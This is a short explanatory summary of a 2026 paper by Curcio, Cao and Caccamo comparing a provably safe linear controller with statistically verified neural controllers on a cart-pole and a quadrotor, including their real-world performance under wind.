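In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) built a linear controller with a mathematical safety proof and neural controllers that had only passed simulated tests, and compared them on real machines. The tests were meant to show with 99 percent confidence that at most 1 percent of runs break a safety or performance limit. In a single test, 459 runs without a violation are enough to show this. But the training procedure repeats the test after each failure, which gives an unsafe controller several chances to pass and lowers the overall confidence below 99 percent.

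The tested region of starting states was 6 times as large as the proved one for a cart that balances a pole, and 224 times as large for a quadrotor. The factors differ because the quadrotor has 12 state variables and the cart has only 4. In both cases, the tested region was on average about 57 percent wider in each direction.

When the real quadrotor flew with a powerful fan blowing, the controller with the proof failed, while both neural controllers completed the course. Curcio and colleagues mainly blame the mismatch between the linear model and the real aircraft. The proof covers only that model, which leaves out wind, so the failure does not contradict the proof.

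Passing the statistical test was not enough either. Two earlier quadrotor controllers had passed it for a smaller region, but neither completed the course in a more detailed simulator from the manufacturer. Either the course took them outside the tested region, or the first simulator was too inaccurate.
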